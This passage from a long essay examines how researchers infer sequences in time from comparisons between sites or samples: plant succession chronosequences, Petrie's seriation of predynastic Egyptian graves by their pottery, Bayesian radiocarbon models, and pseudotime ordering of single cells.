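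In *Rates of Succession and Soil Changes on Southern Lake Michigan Sand Dunes*, Olson (1958) used geological dates for the old shorelines to estimate the ages of the dunes. Dunes of the same age carried very different vegetation, depending on their position and past disturbance. On moist, sheltered slopes, Olson inferred a sequence from basswood to red oak to sugar maple that usually bypassed the stages leading to black oak. He also doubted that forests like those Cowles expected would replace black oak on most dunes. The soil improves most in the first thousand years or so after the sand stops moving, and nutrients continue to wash out of it after that.

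Olson was still comparing different places, so his separate pathways also rest on inferring change over time from differences between sites. His dates showed that age alone does not determine what grows on a dune, but they could not show what had grown on any particular dune before.

Experiments can directly test whether later species depend on soil developed by earlier ones. Lichter (2000) sowed seeds and transplanted seedlings of "late" species on young dunes, where juniper, white pine and red oak all established in barely developed soil. These species might still tend to arrive late, perhaps because their seeds take longer to reach a new dune, so the result is stronger evidence against facilitation by soil than against the order itself.

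### What lay at the bottom of the ponds

Ponds often have rings of vegetation that look like a sequence even when nobody knows their ages. Underwater plants grow in the middle, followed outward by floating plants, reeds, sedges and trees. In 1912 Dachnowski drew these rings as the stages by which a pond fills in and becomes forest.

Researchers can test this using the mud and peat in a pond or bog, which build up in layers with the oldest at the bottom and preserve pollen and seeds from plants that grew there. Heinselman (1963) used the layers at Myrtle Lake in Minnesota to reconstruct its history. The bog had spread over the surrounding land and the water table had risen, leaving open water at a higher level than before instead of forest. In 1970 D. Walker studied pollen in cores from British basins and found transitions so varied that no single sequence stood out as typical.

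Jackson, Futyma and Wilcox (1988), in *A Paleoecological Test of a Classical Hydrosere in the Lake Michigan Dunes*, studied ponds whose relative ages were already known. At Miller Woods in Indiana, five rows of ponds run parallel to the lake shore, with the oldest furthest inland. The youngest ponds contain mostly underwater plants, and the oldest mostly plants that stand above the water, especially cattails. Victor Shelford, an ecologist who studied similar ponds nearby, had argued in 1911 that the remains of a pond's own plants and animals slowly made it shallower and brought on each new stage.

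Jackson and colleagues took a core from a pond in the oldest row, which had formed about 3,000 years ago. For nearly 2,800 years the pond had contained much the same mixture of underwater, floating and standing plants. Within the last 150 years, many of these plants became scarce or vanished, and cattail pollen increased. The change begins at about the depth where ragweed pollen rises, which marks land clearance by European settlers. The mud above that depth also contains cinders, probably from the nearby railways. A railway causeway crossed the pond, and railway construction and logging had been heaviest around the older ponds. The "late" cattail stands therefore resulted mostly from nineteenth-century disturbance.

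Shelford still had part of the order roughly right, because in both the core and the row of ponds a mixed vegetation gives way to standing plants. He was wrong about the cause, and the change was far less gradual than he had imagined. The core could not test his earliest stages, because the sandy sediment at its base recorded them poorly. It also came from a single pond, although pollen from ponds in two other rows shows the same recent change.

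Perhaps 3,000 years is too short for a pond to fill in. Singer, Jackson and colleagues (1996) raised this possibility in *Differentiating Climatic And Successional Influences On Long-Term Development Of A Marsh* and examined a 10,000-year record from another Indiana basin, Portage Marsh. They reasoned that if the filling of the basin drove the changes, its plants should change independently of the vegetation on the surrounding land, whereas a change in climate would affect both at once. About 5,700 years ago, marsh rapidly replaced the open lake at the same time as oak savanna replaced moist forest on the land around it. Climate explains this much more easily than infilling does, though Singer and colleagues thought that the accumulated mud had limited how the marsh could respond.

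### Glacier Bay, where the dates were right

At Glacier Bay in Alaska, historical observations, photographs and geological evidence show when the ice left each site. Cooper's studies, published from 1923, made the bay the standard textbook example of succession on bare glacial debris. In the textbook sequence, mosses and low plants come first, followed by willows, dense alder thickets, spruce and finally hemlock. Alder adds nitrogen to the soil, and in 1955 Crocker and Major measured more nitrogen at older sites with alder than at the youngest sites. Textbooks took this as evidence that spruce needs alder to enrich the soil first.

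Chapin and colleagues (1994) tested this by planting spruce seeds at the sites and in soil taken from them. Germination and seedling survival were not significantly better at alder sites than at sites with only pioneer plants. Overall, alder hindered young spruce more than it helped, although it may help trees that have already grown taller than the alder.

Fastie (1995) then used tree rings to check whether the oldest sites had ever had alder thickets. A spruce growing beneath alder forms narrow rings because the alder suppresses it, then wider ones once it rises above the thicket. Spruces at the sites of intermediate age showed this pattern, but those at the three oldest sites did not, and spruce had also established much faster there. These three sites were 1.2 to 4.0 kilometres from old forest that could supply spruce seed when the ice left, while the younger sites were 7.5 to 34 kilometres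 away. Willow and alder seeds travel further, so those plants could occupy the distant sites first.

More sites along the same bay would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the ground that lost its ice first was also closest to the old forest. We would expect spruce on old ground and alder on younger ground if alder prepares the way for spruce, but also if the oldest sites never had alder thickets. The pattern therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations, and someone would need to examine the tree rings to do so.

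### Abandoned fields and what textbooks left out

Abandoned fields change quickly enough for ecologists to watch. Oosting (1942) compared fields in North Carolina and inferred that different weeds dominated in the first and second years, and a grass called broomsedge in the third. Pines formed closed stands after 10 to 15 years, and oak and hickory replaced them by 70 to 80 years. Oosting dated the pine stands by the age of the trees, which shows when the pines started to grow but not when the farmer left.

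Much of the apparent sequence could come from plants that arrive at about the same time and grow at different speeds. Textbooks described it instead as a relay in which each group of plants makes room for the next, but Oosting and others had noticed that pines were often present within a year of abandonment. Chance also matters at the start. Keever (1950) described two fields where farmers had harvested sweet potatoes in late autumn. The next year, ragweed dominated one and horseweed dominated the other.

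Long-term records do not support the neat stages either. Ecologists had inferred that abandoned fields return to prairie in four stages, but Collins and Adams (1983) concluded from 32 years of permanent-plot records that prairie could return without passing through all four in order. In New Jersey, ecologists who have followed permanent plots in ten old fields since 1958 found no broomsedge stage, although an earlier chronosequence had included one. Some plants classed as "early" stayed for long periods and peaked more than once.

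Many of the researchers behind the classic sequences qualified them, but textbooks kept the simple diagrams and dropped the qualifications. Cowles described different paths for dunes in different positions. Pearsall noted in 1920 that some changes in lakes seemed reversible, and Dachnowski wrote in 1926 that peat layers need not match the rings of plants at the surface. Johnson and Miyanishi quote a journal editor who said, "All these chronosequences cannot be wrong," but they can be if they all depend on the same false assumption.

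### When the substitution works

Walker, Wardle and colleagues (2010), in *The use of chronosequences in studies of ecological succession and soil development*, accept that ecologists misread Glacier Bay, but they think it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole method. They point out that permanent plots, which Cooper began, confirmed the early part of the Glacier Bay sequence. In their view, the substitution is more reliable in some conditions than in others:

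| | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Course of change | Sites grow more alike | Sites diverge, or change stalls |
| Number of species | Few | Many |
| Pace of species replacement | Fast | Slow |
| Disturbance | Rare and mild | Frequent or severe |
| What researchers measure | Plant cover, number of species, build-up of soil organic matter | Which species are present and how abundant they are |

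The case for chronosequences is strongest for soil development over thousands or millions of years. In Hawaii, geologists have dated the lava surfaces, and the same tree species dominates forests on young and old ground, which makes the sites easier to compare. At Cooloola in eastern Australia, a series of dunes indicates that soil nutrients and forest growth increased for about 250,000 years and then declined over roughly another 350,000. These changes are too slow to observe directly, and a disagreement over whether alder came before spruce in the first 200 years would matter little on such a scale. *Soil organic carbon across space and time* (Greco, Liguori and Dubeux, 2026) likewise calls chronosequences indispensable for studying soil carbon, even though differences between sites frequently violate the assumption behind them.

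The problem of unequal histories remains over long timescales. Hotchkiss and colleagues (2000) showed that past changes in climate would have made soils develop at different rates at different Hawaiian sites. The order of the stages there may be sound, but the time between them is less certain.

The conditions in the table are also hard to apply. To know whether sites are growing more alike, researchers need to know something about the sites' histories, which is what they hoped to learn from the chronosequence. Walker and colleagues therefore ask for several independent lines of evidence, such as tree rings, old maps, fossils or repeated measurements. Johnson and Miyanishi also want strong tests, so the two sides agree about what a good study needs. They differ mainly over how much to trust the method on questions that nobody can test directly.

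### Going back to the same places

Suppose a grass covers 10 per cent of a field abandoned 10 years ago, 30 per cent of one abandoned 20 years ago and 50 per cent of one abandoned 30 years ago. Space-for-time substitution predicts that in another 10 years the grass will cover 30 per cent of the youngest field and 50 per cent of the middle one. But the first survey would look the same if the fields differed only because of their soil and the grass weren't spreading, in which case a return visit would find 10, 30 and 50 per cent again.

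Foster and Tilman (2000), in *Dynamic and static views of succession*, carried out this kind of test at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. They resurveyed 19 abandoned fields in 1997, 14 years after the first survey, and compared the changes with those the 1983 chronosequence predicted. The chronosequence predicted many changes in species abundance accurately but predicted changes in the number of species poorly. Change was generally slower in older fields. Foster and Tilman concluded that the chronosequence method was valid for basic patterns of succession.

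This result supports Walker and colleagues in general but conflicts with their table, where the number of species is one of the more predictable measurements and abundance one of the less predictable. A Scottish study by Hester, Mitchell and Hewison, *What drives divergence from chronosequence-based predictions of birch forest succession?*, found the opposite when it compared predictions with 34 years of change as birch forest replaced heather moorland. The number of species changed much as predicted, but individual species varied in how well they matched the predictions. Heather declined as predicted, bilberry remained abundant for much longer than expected, and common bent, a grass, did not follow the prediction at any site. It's therefore hard to say in advance which measurements will be reliable at a new site.

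In *Space-for-time substitution misleads projections of plant community and stand-structure development after disturbance*, Kreyling (2024) resampled a 20-year-old study of subalpine conifer forests. The original comparison of sites indicated that clear-cutting had shifted the plant community away from that of old forest, with no sign of a return over two decades. The resampling showed that the community had begun to return, although Kreyling estimated that full recovery would take 100 to 200 years.

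By contrast, Řehounková, Tichý and Prach (2024), in *Succession in abandoned fields*, found good agreement between 129 samples from fields of different ages in a Czech landscape and 26 samples from six plots surveyed repeatedly. In both sets, moister fields became woodland within about 25 to 30 years, while dry fields remained mostly grassland for decades. Řehounková and colleagues analysed dry and moist fields separately, which avoided treating dry grassland as an early stage of moist woodland. Six plots are enough to reveal a serious error in the general pattern, but too few to show much about how individual fields vary.

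Ecologists can check an inferred sequence by returning to the same plots, because counting plants leaves them in place, whereas biologists usually destroy a cell when they measure its gene activity. Before returning to each plot, ecologists should write down the predicted order and pace of change, and they should record any disturbance between visits. At one of the Scottish sites, sheep grazing stopped in about 1990, and two species that sheep tend to suppress kept spreading although the chronosequence predicted a decline. Hester and colleagues think the end of grazing was the main reason. If so, the inferred sequence could still be right for earlier decades, when sheep grazed there.

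To find out what happened at a site, researchers need a record laid down there, such as tree rings or layers of mud. These records have gaps. Some plants leave few traces, and Singer and colleagues estimated that one of their cores from Portage Marsh had lost 350 to 650 years of recent sediment. But an incomplete record can still be useful. A reliable record from one site that skipped a certain stage is enough to refute the claim that every site must pass through it, whereas supporting that claim takes records from many sites.

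## Egyptian graves put in order by their pottery

Unlike the ecologists at Glacier Bay, who knew when the ice had left each site, the British archaeologist Flinders Petrie had no dates for the thousands of prehistoric graves he dug up in Upper Egypt in the 1890s. Barrass explains in *Archaeological Heroes* that Petrie could not link the graves to one another through layers of earth, or to any list of kings. He put them in order by comparing their pots. His order has mostly held up, but he placed its beginning more than 4,000 years too early.

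### Nine hundred slips of card

At Naqada, on the west bank of the Nile, Petrie's workers cleared about 2,200 graves. The dead lay curled on one side, among pots that looked "wholly un-Egyptian", and Petrie at first took them for a new race of invaders from Libya. According to the Whipple Library, the French archaeologist Jacques de Morgan corrected him by identifying them as predynastic, meaning they lived before the First Dynasty of Egyptian kings.

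Petrie published a first ordering in 1899. Looking back in *Prehistoric Egypt* (1920), he described how he had done it. He chose 900 graves that each held at least five types of pottery, about a quarter of the total from Naqada and two other cemeteries according to World Archaeology's *Petrie at Naqada*. He gave each grave a slip of card, ruled the slip into columns for the different classes of pottery, and wrote in the types he had found. The slips stood on boards in columns of about 50, so he could look over hundreds of graves at once and move them around. Then he proceeded roughly like this:

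1. He noticed that jars with wavy ledge handles formed a gradual series, from round jars to narrow cylinders, and used it to begin dividing up the pottery.
2. Many graves held pots unlike those found with wavy-handled jars. He ranked these graves by how many types they shared with the wavy-handled series. The fewer they shared, the more red pots with white-line designs they contained, so he put the white-lined pots at the far end.
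3. He moved slips to bring graves with the same type closer together, as long as this did not scatter other types. He reasoned that mistakes in the order would usually spread a type out, so the order with the shortest total range was the most probable.
4. He cut the finished line into 51 sections with equal numbers of graves and numbered them from 30 to 80. He called these numbers sequence dates, and left those below 30 free for older finds.

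Each section held 17 or 18 graves. Petrie stressed that the sections did not cover equal lengths of time, and he suspected that the early ones covered more years because fewer people were buried with pots then. Excavators could date a new grave on the spot by looking up its pots in *The Corpus of Prehistoric Pottery*, which gave the sequence dates of each form.

Because Petrie moved the slips to shorten the ranges of the pottery types, the short ranges in his finished series are weak evidence that fashions changed quickly. The same sorting would shorten the ranges even in a cemetery where everyone had died in the same year. Graves left out of the sorting provide a better test. For a later cemetery, Petrie sorted 100 slips, listed the range of each type, and then used the list to date 180 more graves, expecting contradictions if the order was wrong. This tests which graves belong near each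 other, but not which end of the series is earlier, since the reversed order would fit equally well.

### Where the direction came from

Petrie ordered the pots by resemblance, with the white-lined pots at one end and the cylindrical jars at the other. He used decline in style to decide which end was older. He had already classed some pottery as late because it looked "manifestly decadent in style", and he saw the same decline in the wavy-handled jars. The round jars have ledge handles that someone could grip. Along the series the handles shrink to a wavy line of decoration, and the last jars are plain. *Radiocarbon Dating of Early Egyptian Pot Residues* calls this "degradation of form" principle one of the cornerstones of his method.

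This argument has some merit, since a decorative line where a handle could go is easier to explain if there was once a handle. But it depends on the details of this one kind of jar, and a general rule about progress could have led Petrie to the opposite order. The Whipple Library describes his scheme as a development from simple to complex, in line with the evolutionary anthropology of his time. If he had applied that rule to these jars, he would have put the plain cylinders first, because they are simpler than round jars with moulded handles, and reversed the whole series.

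Petrie later found a fixed point that did not depend on either rule. The tombs of the First Dynasty kings contain royal names, and their pottery belongs at the cylindrical end of his sequence. He placed the start of the dynasty at sequence date 79, almost the top of the scale. The direction is therefore right, and showing this no longer requires any assumption about decline.

In one case, Petrie could also compare decline with independent dates. In *Methods & Aims in Archaeology* (1904), he described pits at Gurob in which people had burned vases, clothes and other goods, then covered them with earth, which made later mixing very unlikely. Egyptian objects dated four of these groups to the reigns of Amenhotep III, Tutankhamun, Ramesses II and Seti II. From the earliest reign to the latest, the Aegean-style jars in the groups changed from well-made and round to coarse and unpainted. If quality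 had nothing to do with date, four groups would fall into that order once in 24 times, so the likelihood ratio is at most 24. That is decent evidence that this kind of jar declined, although Petrie knew the dates when he judged the jars. It is only weak evidence that wavy-handled jars, made some two thousand years earlier, declined too.

Elsewhere Petrie used decline to date objects with no recorded graves. Ivory figures from dated graves became cruder between sequence dates 34 and 42. Petrie assumed that other work in ivory had declined in parallel, so he dated some finely carved tusks to before 40, "more likely about 35". The tusks therefore cannot count as further evidence of decline, just as Pair-non-Pair could not support the style chronology used to date it.

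When he excavated the early town at Abydos, he recorded the level of each piece of pottery, and one elaborately patterned jar lay too high for its place in the series. He decided that it was either an imitation of older work or an old jar that someone had dug up in antiquity. Either explanation could be true of a single jar, but if every misplaced jar is explained this way, the layers can never be evidence against the series.

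### Five graves and two possible orders

An example with five imaginary graves shows what resemblance can and can't establish. Grave 1 holds pottery type A, grave 2 holds A and B, grave 3 holds B and C, grave 4 holds C and D, and grave 5 holds D. Assume that each type was in use for one unbroken period, and that the graves containing it are next to each other when all five are in date order.

Each type occurs in two graves, and those two must be neighbours, so grave 1 goes next to 2, 2 next to 3, 3 next to 4, and 4 next to 5. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit, 1-2-3-4-5 and its reverse, 5-4-3-2-1. The assumption could have failed here, because a sixth grave with both A and D would not fit anywhere in the line.

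In 1951 the American sociologist W. S. Robinson turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. He gave every pair of deposits a similarity score, based on the percentages of each pottery type, and set out the scores in a square table. With the number of shared types as the score, the five graves give this:

| Grave | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
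| **2** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table's diagonal compares each grave with itself. When the graves are in a correct order, the numbers never rise with distance from the diagonal along any row or column. Mathematicians call a table with this property a Robinson matrix. Seriation means rearranging the rows and columns together until the table has this property, or comes as close as possible.

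The British statistician David Kendall returned to Petrie's problem in the 1960s. He used a table with a row for each grave and a column for each type, with a 1 wherever the grave contains the type. In a perfect order, the 1s in every column form an unbroken run. Kendall proved that if a perfect order exists, the perfect orders are exactly those that turn the table counting the types shared by each pair of graves into a Robinson matrix. In this ideal case, a researcher who keeps only these counts loses no information about the order.

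Nobody can try every order of 900 graves, so researchers need a shortcut. Natik and Smith (2021), in *Consistency of Spectral Seriation*, analyse a popular one, the spectral method, and use Petrie's graves to introduce it. For the five graves it works like this:

1. Link two graves if they share a type.
2. Build a matrix called the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the number of links a grave has, each linked pair gets −1, and every other entry is 0.
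3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors. These are lists of numbers, one for each grave, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and gives every grave the same number, which is no help. Take the list with the second-smallest eigenvalue instead.
4. Sort the graves by their numbers in that list.

Here the second-smallest eigenvalue is about 0.38, and its list is 0.60, 0.37, 0, −0.37, −0.60, which sorts the graves correctly. The method works because, among all lists that add up to zero and whose squares add up to 1, this one has the smallest sum of squared differences between linked graves. Changing every sign gives an equally good list that sorts the graves in the reverse order. The gaps between the numbers reflect the pattern of links and don't measure time, even though graves 1 and 2 are 0.23 apart and graves 2 and 3 are 0.37 apart.

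Natik and Smith expect the mirror-image order to cause little trouble in practice, because a little extra information rules it out. For example, if the pit of grave 2 cuts through grave 4, grave 4 must be older, so the order from oldest to youngest is 5-4-3-2-1. Researchers who build family trees of AI models from similarity alone face the same ambiguity about which end is oldest.

The time between the graves is still unknown. If grave 5 dates to 3700 BC and grave 1 to 3500 BC, the other three lie within those 200 years, but all three could date from the first decade or the last. Dating grave 3 as well would narrow the possible dates for graves 2 and 4.

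### Lines that are not timelines

Suppose that all five graves date from the same year, that type A was the cheapest pottery and D the most expensive, and that each family bought either one type or two types adjacent in price. The table of shared types would be identical, and the spectral method would return the same perfect line, but the line would rank the families by wealth. Villages along a river could produce the same table if each traded mainly with its neighbours, and so could graves whose pots served different purposes. A clean Robinson matrix shows that one gradient can account for the similarities, but that gradient need not be time.

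Petrie could partly rule out region as an explanation, because he reported the same prehistoric styles over more than 300 miles, from Gerzeh to Naqada, though in Nubia they occurred alongside local types. Wealth is harder to rule out. He excluded the poorest graves by requiring five types of pottery, but the remaining graves still differed in wealth.

Location within a cemetery provides a separate check. In 1957 the German archaeologist Werner Kaiser revised Petrie's scheme by studying where different pots lay in the cemetery at Armant, which seems to have spread across the ground as people added graves. Wealth alone would probably not produce that pattern unless rich and poor families had separate plots. Kaiser grouped the graves into broader periods, which later archaeologists refined. Hendrickx and Bavay (2002) illustrated the periods, as they stood in 1999, with wavy-handled and cylindrical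 jars.

Even when time is the main influence, chance can hide it. A grave may lack a common type because the family had none at the time, or because robbers took the pot. Issartel, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Minimax optimal seriation in polynomial time*, worked out how accurately any method can order items when their similarities are noisy but the underlying similarity falls steadily with distance along the line. Even with the best method, the worst-placed item is typically off by a fraction of the line proportional to √(log *n* / *n*), where *n* is the number of items. Going from 100 graves to 900 therefore divides this error by only about 2.5.

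Recovering the exact order is harder. In *Active Seriation* (2026), Cheshire and Issartel study researchers who can choose which pairs to compare and can repeat the comparisons. What matters is the quantity

Δ²*T* / (σ²*n*),

where Δ is the smallest difference between neighbouring entries in the true similarity table, σ is the size of the noise, and *T* is the total number of comparisons. If this is below a certain multiple of the natural logarithm of *n*, then for any method there are cases where it fails at least half the time. Well above that level, the chance of failure falls exponentially. An archaeologist is worse off than this, because nobody can dig the same grave twice to get a fresh sample of pots.

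Cheshire and Issartel also let researchers start with some items already in their correct order. The number of comparisons needed then depends mainly on how many items are left to place. If stratigraphy has fixed the order of half the graves, about half as many comparisons may be enough.

### When data have no direction

Could better measurements reveal the direction of time without an anchor? In *Robust SDE Parameter Estimation Under Missing Time Information Setting* (2026), Tran, Tran and Nguyen study quantities that change under a regular pull, called the drift, and random jolts. The values are recorded at equal intervals, but their order is then lost.

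Their first theorem concerns reversible processes. Imagine a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking at random. The marble rolls towards the middle, gets knocked away, and rolls back. Once it has settled into this routine, a film of it looks the same in either direction. Any series of positions is exactly as probable as the same series reversed:

*p*(*x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*ₙ, …, *x*₁, *x*₀).

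No statistical test can find the direction from such data, however long the film is.

The second theorem concerns irreversible processes, which also have a steady circulation, as if someone were stirring the bowl. Tran and colleagues argue that researchers can identify the direction in this case. They compare the steps in each candidate order with a prediction based on the random jolts and the overall distribution of the values, and choose the order with the smaller error.

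They only sketch the proof, and I would not rely on the result without some outside information about the process.

A film of a stirred bowl, played backwards, looks just like a film of a bowl stirred the other way. For the linear processes that Tran and colleagues concentrate on, reversing a settled process gives another process of the same kind with the circulation reversed. A researcher who doesn't already know which way the circulation runs can't tell which film is playing forwards. Knowing something about the drift or the starting state would settle the question.

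The pottery in the five-grave example has the same symmetry. A type that comes into use once and goes out of use once still does so when the order of the graves is reversed, so unbroken use cannot show which end of the sequence is earlier. If fashions usually spread quickly and died out slowly, that asymmetry could show the direction, but archaeologists would first have to establish the rule using pots with independent dates.

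### Layers, tree rings and named kings

Stratigraphy, the study of layers, shows which way a sequence runs in time without any theory about pots. In undisturbed ground the lower layer formed first, and a pit is younger than whatever it cuts through. This usually gives only a partial order, because two pits that never touch could have been dug in either order. It also gives only a rough idea of how much time separates the layers. Petrie estimated that mud-brick towns in Egypt rose by about 20 inches a century, so ten feet of debris would represent some 600 years if the rate stayed constant.

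Old objects can also end up in later layers. Petrie accepted that this could mislead an excavator about a single find, and he put more trust in objects that were found together several times under different conditions.

Tree rings provide order, direction and spacing together. In a seasonal climate a tree usually adds one ring a year, from the inside out, and the rings are wider in good years. Researchers match the pattern of wide and narrow rings in one timber with the overlapping part of another, building a chain much longer than the life of any one tree. If the chain reaches a living tree, that tree anchors it and gives every ring a calendar year. Without an anchor the chain "floats", and researchers may know that one ring formed 83 years after another but not in which century. Petrie's line of graves also floated, as World Archaeology points out, and it had no annual count to provide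 the spacing.

An object with a king's name can help date a series, but it normally shows only that a deposit is no older than that king. People kept heirlooms, and workshops sometimes put the names of earlier kings on scarabs. Large deposits are safer evidence. The rubbish heaps of Akhenaten's palace at Amarna held nearly a hundred dated objects and more than 1,300 pieces of Aegean pottery, and the palace was abandoned soon after his reign. Petrie could therefore date the Aegean pottery without first deciding how its style had developed.

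### When the assumed order shapes the dates

Archaeologists now often combine such evidence with radiocarbon dates in a Bayesian model, as Quiles and colleagues did at Chauvet. They can specify in the model that one phase came before another, which makes the dates more precise if stratigraphy supports that order. But when the order is based only on a theory, the resulting dates depend on that theory too.

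Suppose an archaeologist assigns grave X to an earlier phase than grave Y because of their jars. A laboratory then dates X to 3450 BC and Y to 3500 BC, each with a standard error of 50 years, so X appears to be 50 years younger. But if the archaeologist enters "X is older than Y" as a constraint, with no other assumptions about the ages, the model's average dates become about 3496 BC for X and 3454 BC for Y, making X about 42 years older. Even if the laboratory had dated both graves to exactly 3500 BC, the model would have placed them about 56 years apart.

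The modelled radiocarbon dates cannot confirm the order of the jars, because X would have come out older whatever the laboratory had measured. Someone who sees only those dates might mistake them for confirmation.

Running the model again without the constraint tests the assumed order. In this example, the unconstrained run gives X only a 24 per cent chance of being older, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, or mild evidence against the assumed order. The test becomes much stronger with more graves. If two phases are 100 years apart and a laboratory dates ten graves from each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 22 years, assuming that the graves within each phase are close in age and the errors are independent. The order should then be clear without the constraint. Modelling programs can also measure how badly the dates fit an assumed order, and a serious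 misfit is evidence against it.

### Petrie's order and the radiocarbon dates

In 2013 Michael Dee and colleagues published a Bayesian model of early Egypt that combined radiocarbon dates with archaeological evidence, including the order of the periods. CHISE's *Naqada culture* gives about 4400 BC as the culture's conventional start and reports that the 2013 study moved it to between 3800 and 3700 BC. The model put the start of the First Dynasty at around 3100 BC, which leaves only 600 to 700 years for the whole sequence.

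These dates are good evidence for when the periods began and how long they lasted. They are weaker evidence that Petrie had the periods in the right order, because that order was an input to the model. Pottery also helps decide which period a grave belongs to. *Radiocarbon Dating of Early Egyptian Pot Residues* notes that archaeologists treat wavy-handled jars as a sign of a date after Naqada IIB. Stronger support for the order comes from the royal tombs at its late end and from later excavations, which Barrass says have generally confirmed the results of serial ordering.

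Petrie's spacing was much less accurate. He thought that the graves began in about 8000 BC at the latest and that the 50 or so sequence dates covered about 2,500 years, or 50 years each. On the radiocarbon chronology they average about 13 years. He based the 2,500 years on several arguments, from the number of graves, rates of erosion, the depth of Nile mud and the length of civilisations. In the last argument, he took the average Egyptian civilisation to have lasted 1,300 years and counted two of them in the graves. But he needed a chronology of Egypt to measure that average, and his own put the First Dynasty at 5500 BC. He dismissed a rival chronology from Berlin, which put it at 3400 BC, as "impossible". The Berlin date now looks about 300 years too early, and Petrie's about 2,400 years too early.

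Radiocarbon can test Petrie's order only coarsely. He believed that he could usually place a rich grave within about four sequence dates, or roughly 50 years on the new chronology. A single radiocarbon date from this period often has a range of a century or more, so it could show that he had misplaced a grave by 20 sequence dates, but probably not by two. Radiocarbon dates are also scarce, partly because Egyptian law forbids the export of archaeological finds. For most neighbouring graves in his sequence, the resemblance between their pots is still the main evidence for which came first.

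## Cells put in order by their gene activity

Much as Petrie compared 900 graves by their pottery, biologists now compare thousands of cells by the activity of thousands of genes. They usually want to know how one kind of cell turns into another, such as how a stem cell becomes heart muscle. Single-cell RNA sequencing breaks a cell open to count its RNA molecules, the working copies it makes of its active genes. This destroys the cell, so biologists can measure each cell only once and cannot follow it as it changes.

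Cells rarely change in step, so one sample can contain many stages. On the same day, a culture may hold stem cells, half-changed cells and finished muscle cells. In 2014 biologists introduced the term "pseudotime" for a cell's position along an inferred path of change, computed from its gene activity. Seven years later there were more than 40 methods for computing it, according to *PseudotimeDE* (Song and Li, 2021).

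### From a table of counts to an order

The methods differ in detail, but most work roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose genes, often the one or two thousand whose activity varies most between cells.
2. A program reduces the dimensions. With 2,000 genes, each cell is a point in a space with 2,000 axes, and the program compresses this to a few axes while trying to keep similar cells close together. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which the cells differ most.
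3. The program fits a path through the cloud of points, either a single curve or a branching tree.
4. Researchers choose a starting cell or group of cells.
5. The program projects each cell onto the path. If the path is 10 units long and the nearest point on it lies 3 units from the start, the cell's pseudotime is 0.3. This doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the real time has passed.

A theory of development can influence almost every step. Someone who selects genes known to be active in muscle will probably find a path towards muscle. Choosing the most variable genes avoids this, but the largest differences between cells may come from cell division or from stress during handling. The choice of starting cell matters even more because, as with Petrie's graves, the similarities between cells fit the reversed order equally well. Researchers usually start from the cells they believe to be least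 developed. Song and Li specified the start for single paths, and both the start and the ends for branching ones.

*Order Under Uncertainty* (Campbell and Yau, 2016) describes the choice of how to reduce dimensions as subjective too. Researchers look for a plot with a smooth path that could plausibly represent the process they are studying, then check it against genes whose timing they already know. For one set of cells turning into muscle, Campbell and Yau got three different routes through the same points by varying how smooth they expected the path to be.

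### Testing the genes that set the order

Once the cells are in order, researchers usually ask which genes change along the path. If they test the same genes they used to order the cells, they repeat Morgan's mistake in statistical form. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) call this "double dipping" in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. They simulated 500 cells with five genes, drawing every count from the same distribution, so there were no real differences to find. They had a program divide the cells into two groups, then tested each gene for a difference between them. All five p-values were small, because the program had chosen the groups to be as different as possible.

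The same thing happens when cells are put in order. Suppose a researcher measures ten unrelated genes in 200 cells, scales the genes to vary equally, and orders the cells along the first principal component. This component captures at least a tenth of the total variation, because ten components together account for all of it and the first accounts for the most. The squared correlations between the genes and the order therefore average at least 0.1, compared with about 0.005 for an order unrelated to the genes. A typical correlation is about 0.32, and with 200 cells the usual test gives this a p-value below 1 in 100,000.

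Using more genes reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 2,000 cells and 2,000 unrelated genes, random-matrix theory predicts that the average squared correlation between a gene and the inferred path will be about four times its chance level. Roughly a third of the genes would then pass a test that only 5 per cent should pass. If many genes really change together, they mostly determine the path, so any one irrelevant gene has little influence on it. Double dipping therefore does the most harm when there is little or no real path to find.

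Neufeld and colleagues point out that the published guides to two popular software packages, Monocle3 and Seurat, use the same data for both steps.

### When the order itself is uncertain

Most programs give each cell one pseudotime with no margin of error. Campbell and Yau analysed three published datasets with a probabilistic model that produces many plausible orders. In the muscle data, the 95 per cent interval for a cell typically covered about a quarter of the path. With an interval that wide, one can place a cell near the beginning, middle or end, but can seldom tell which of two neighbours comes first.

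They then tested the genes again under each plausible order. In the muscle data, the gene *ITGAE* passed the test under the single best order but in only 9 per cent of the others. *ID1*, which has a known role in muscle development, passed in all of them. Across the three datasets, about half of the genes that passed under the best order passed in fewer than 95 per cent of the plausible ones. Some of these genes may really change in activity, but a researcher who relied on a single order would report them with far too much confidence.

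Song and Li designed PseudotimeDE to include this uncertainty in the test:

1. Infer the order from all the cells and measure how strongly each gene varies along it.
2. Draw a random 80 per cent of the cells and infer the order again from the beginning. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Shuffle each of these orders among its cells, which breaks any link with gene activity, and measure the genes again.
4. Compare the original result for a gene with its 1,000 shuffled results. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled results that are at least as strong.

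They tested PseudotimeDE on simulated data, where they knew which genes changed. Three datasets had 500 cells on a single path, with different amounts of noise, and a fourth had 750 cells on a branching path. In each, 1,000 of the 5,000 genes changed. Four rival methods that treated pseudotime as known gave too many very small p-values to genes that didn't change, although one of them was roughly accurate over the whole range of p-values. PseudotimeDE came closest to the target of 5 per cent false discoveries among the reported genes.

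Inferring the order repeatedly from subsamples of the cells can also show that a path depends on which cells are included. On the branching data, Monocle3 found the branch when it had all the cells but missed it in more than half of the subsamples. In real bone marrow cells from mice, another program, Slingshot, found two branches in the full data and three in 40 per cent of the subsamples.

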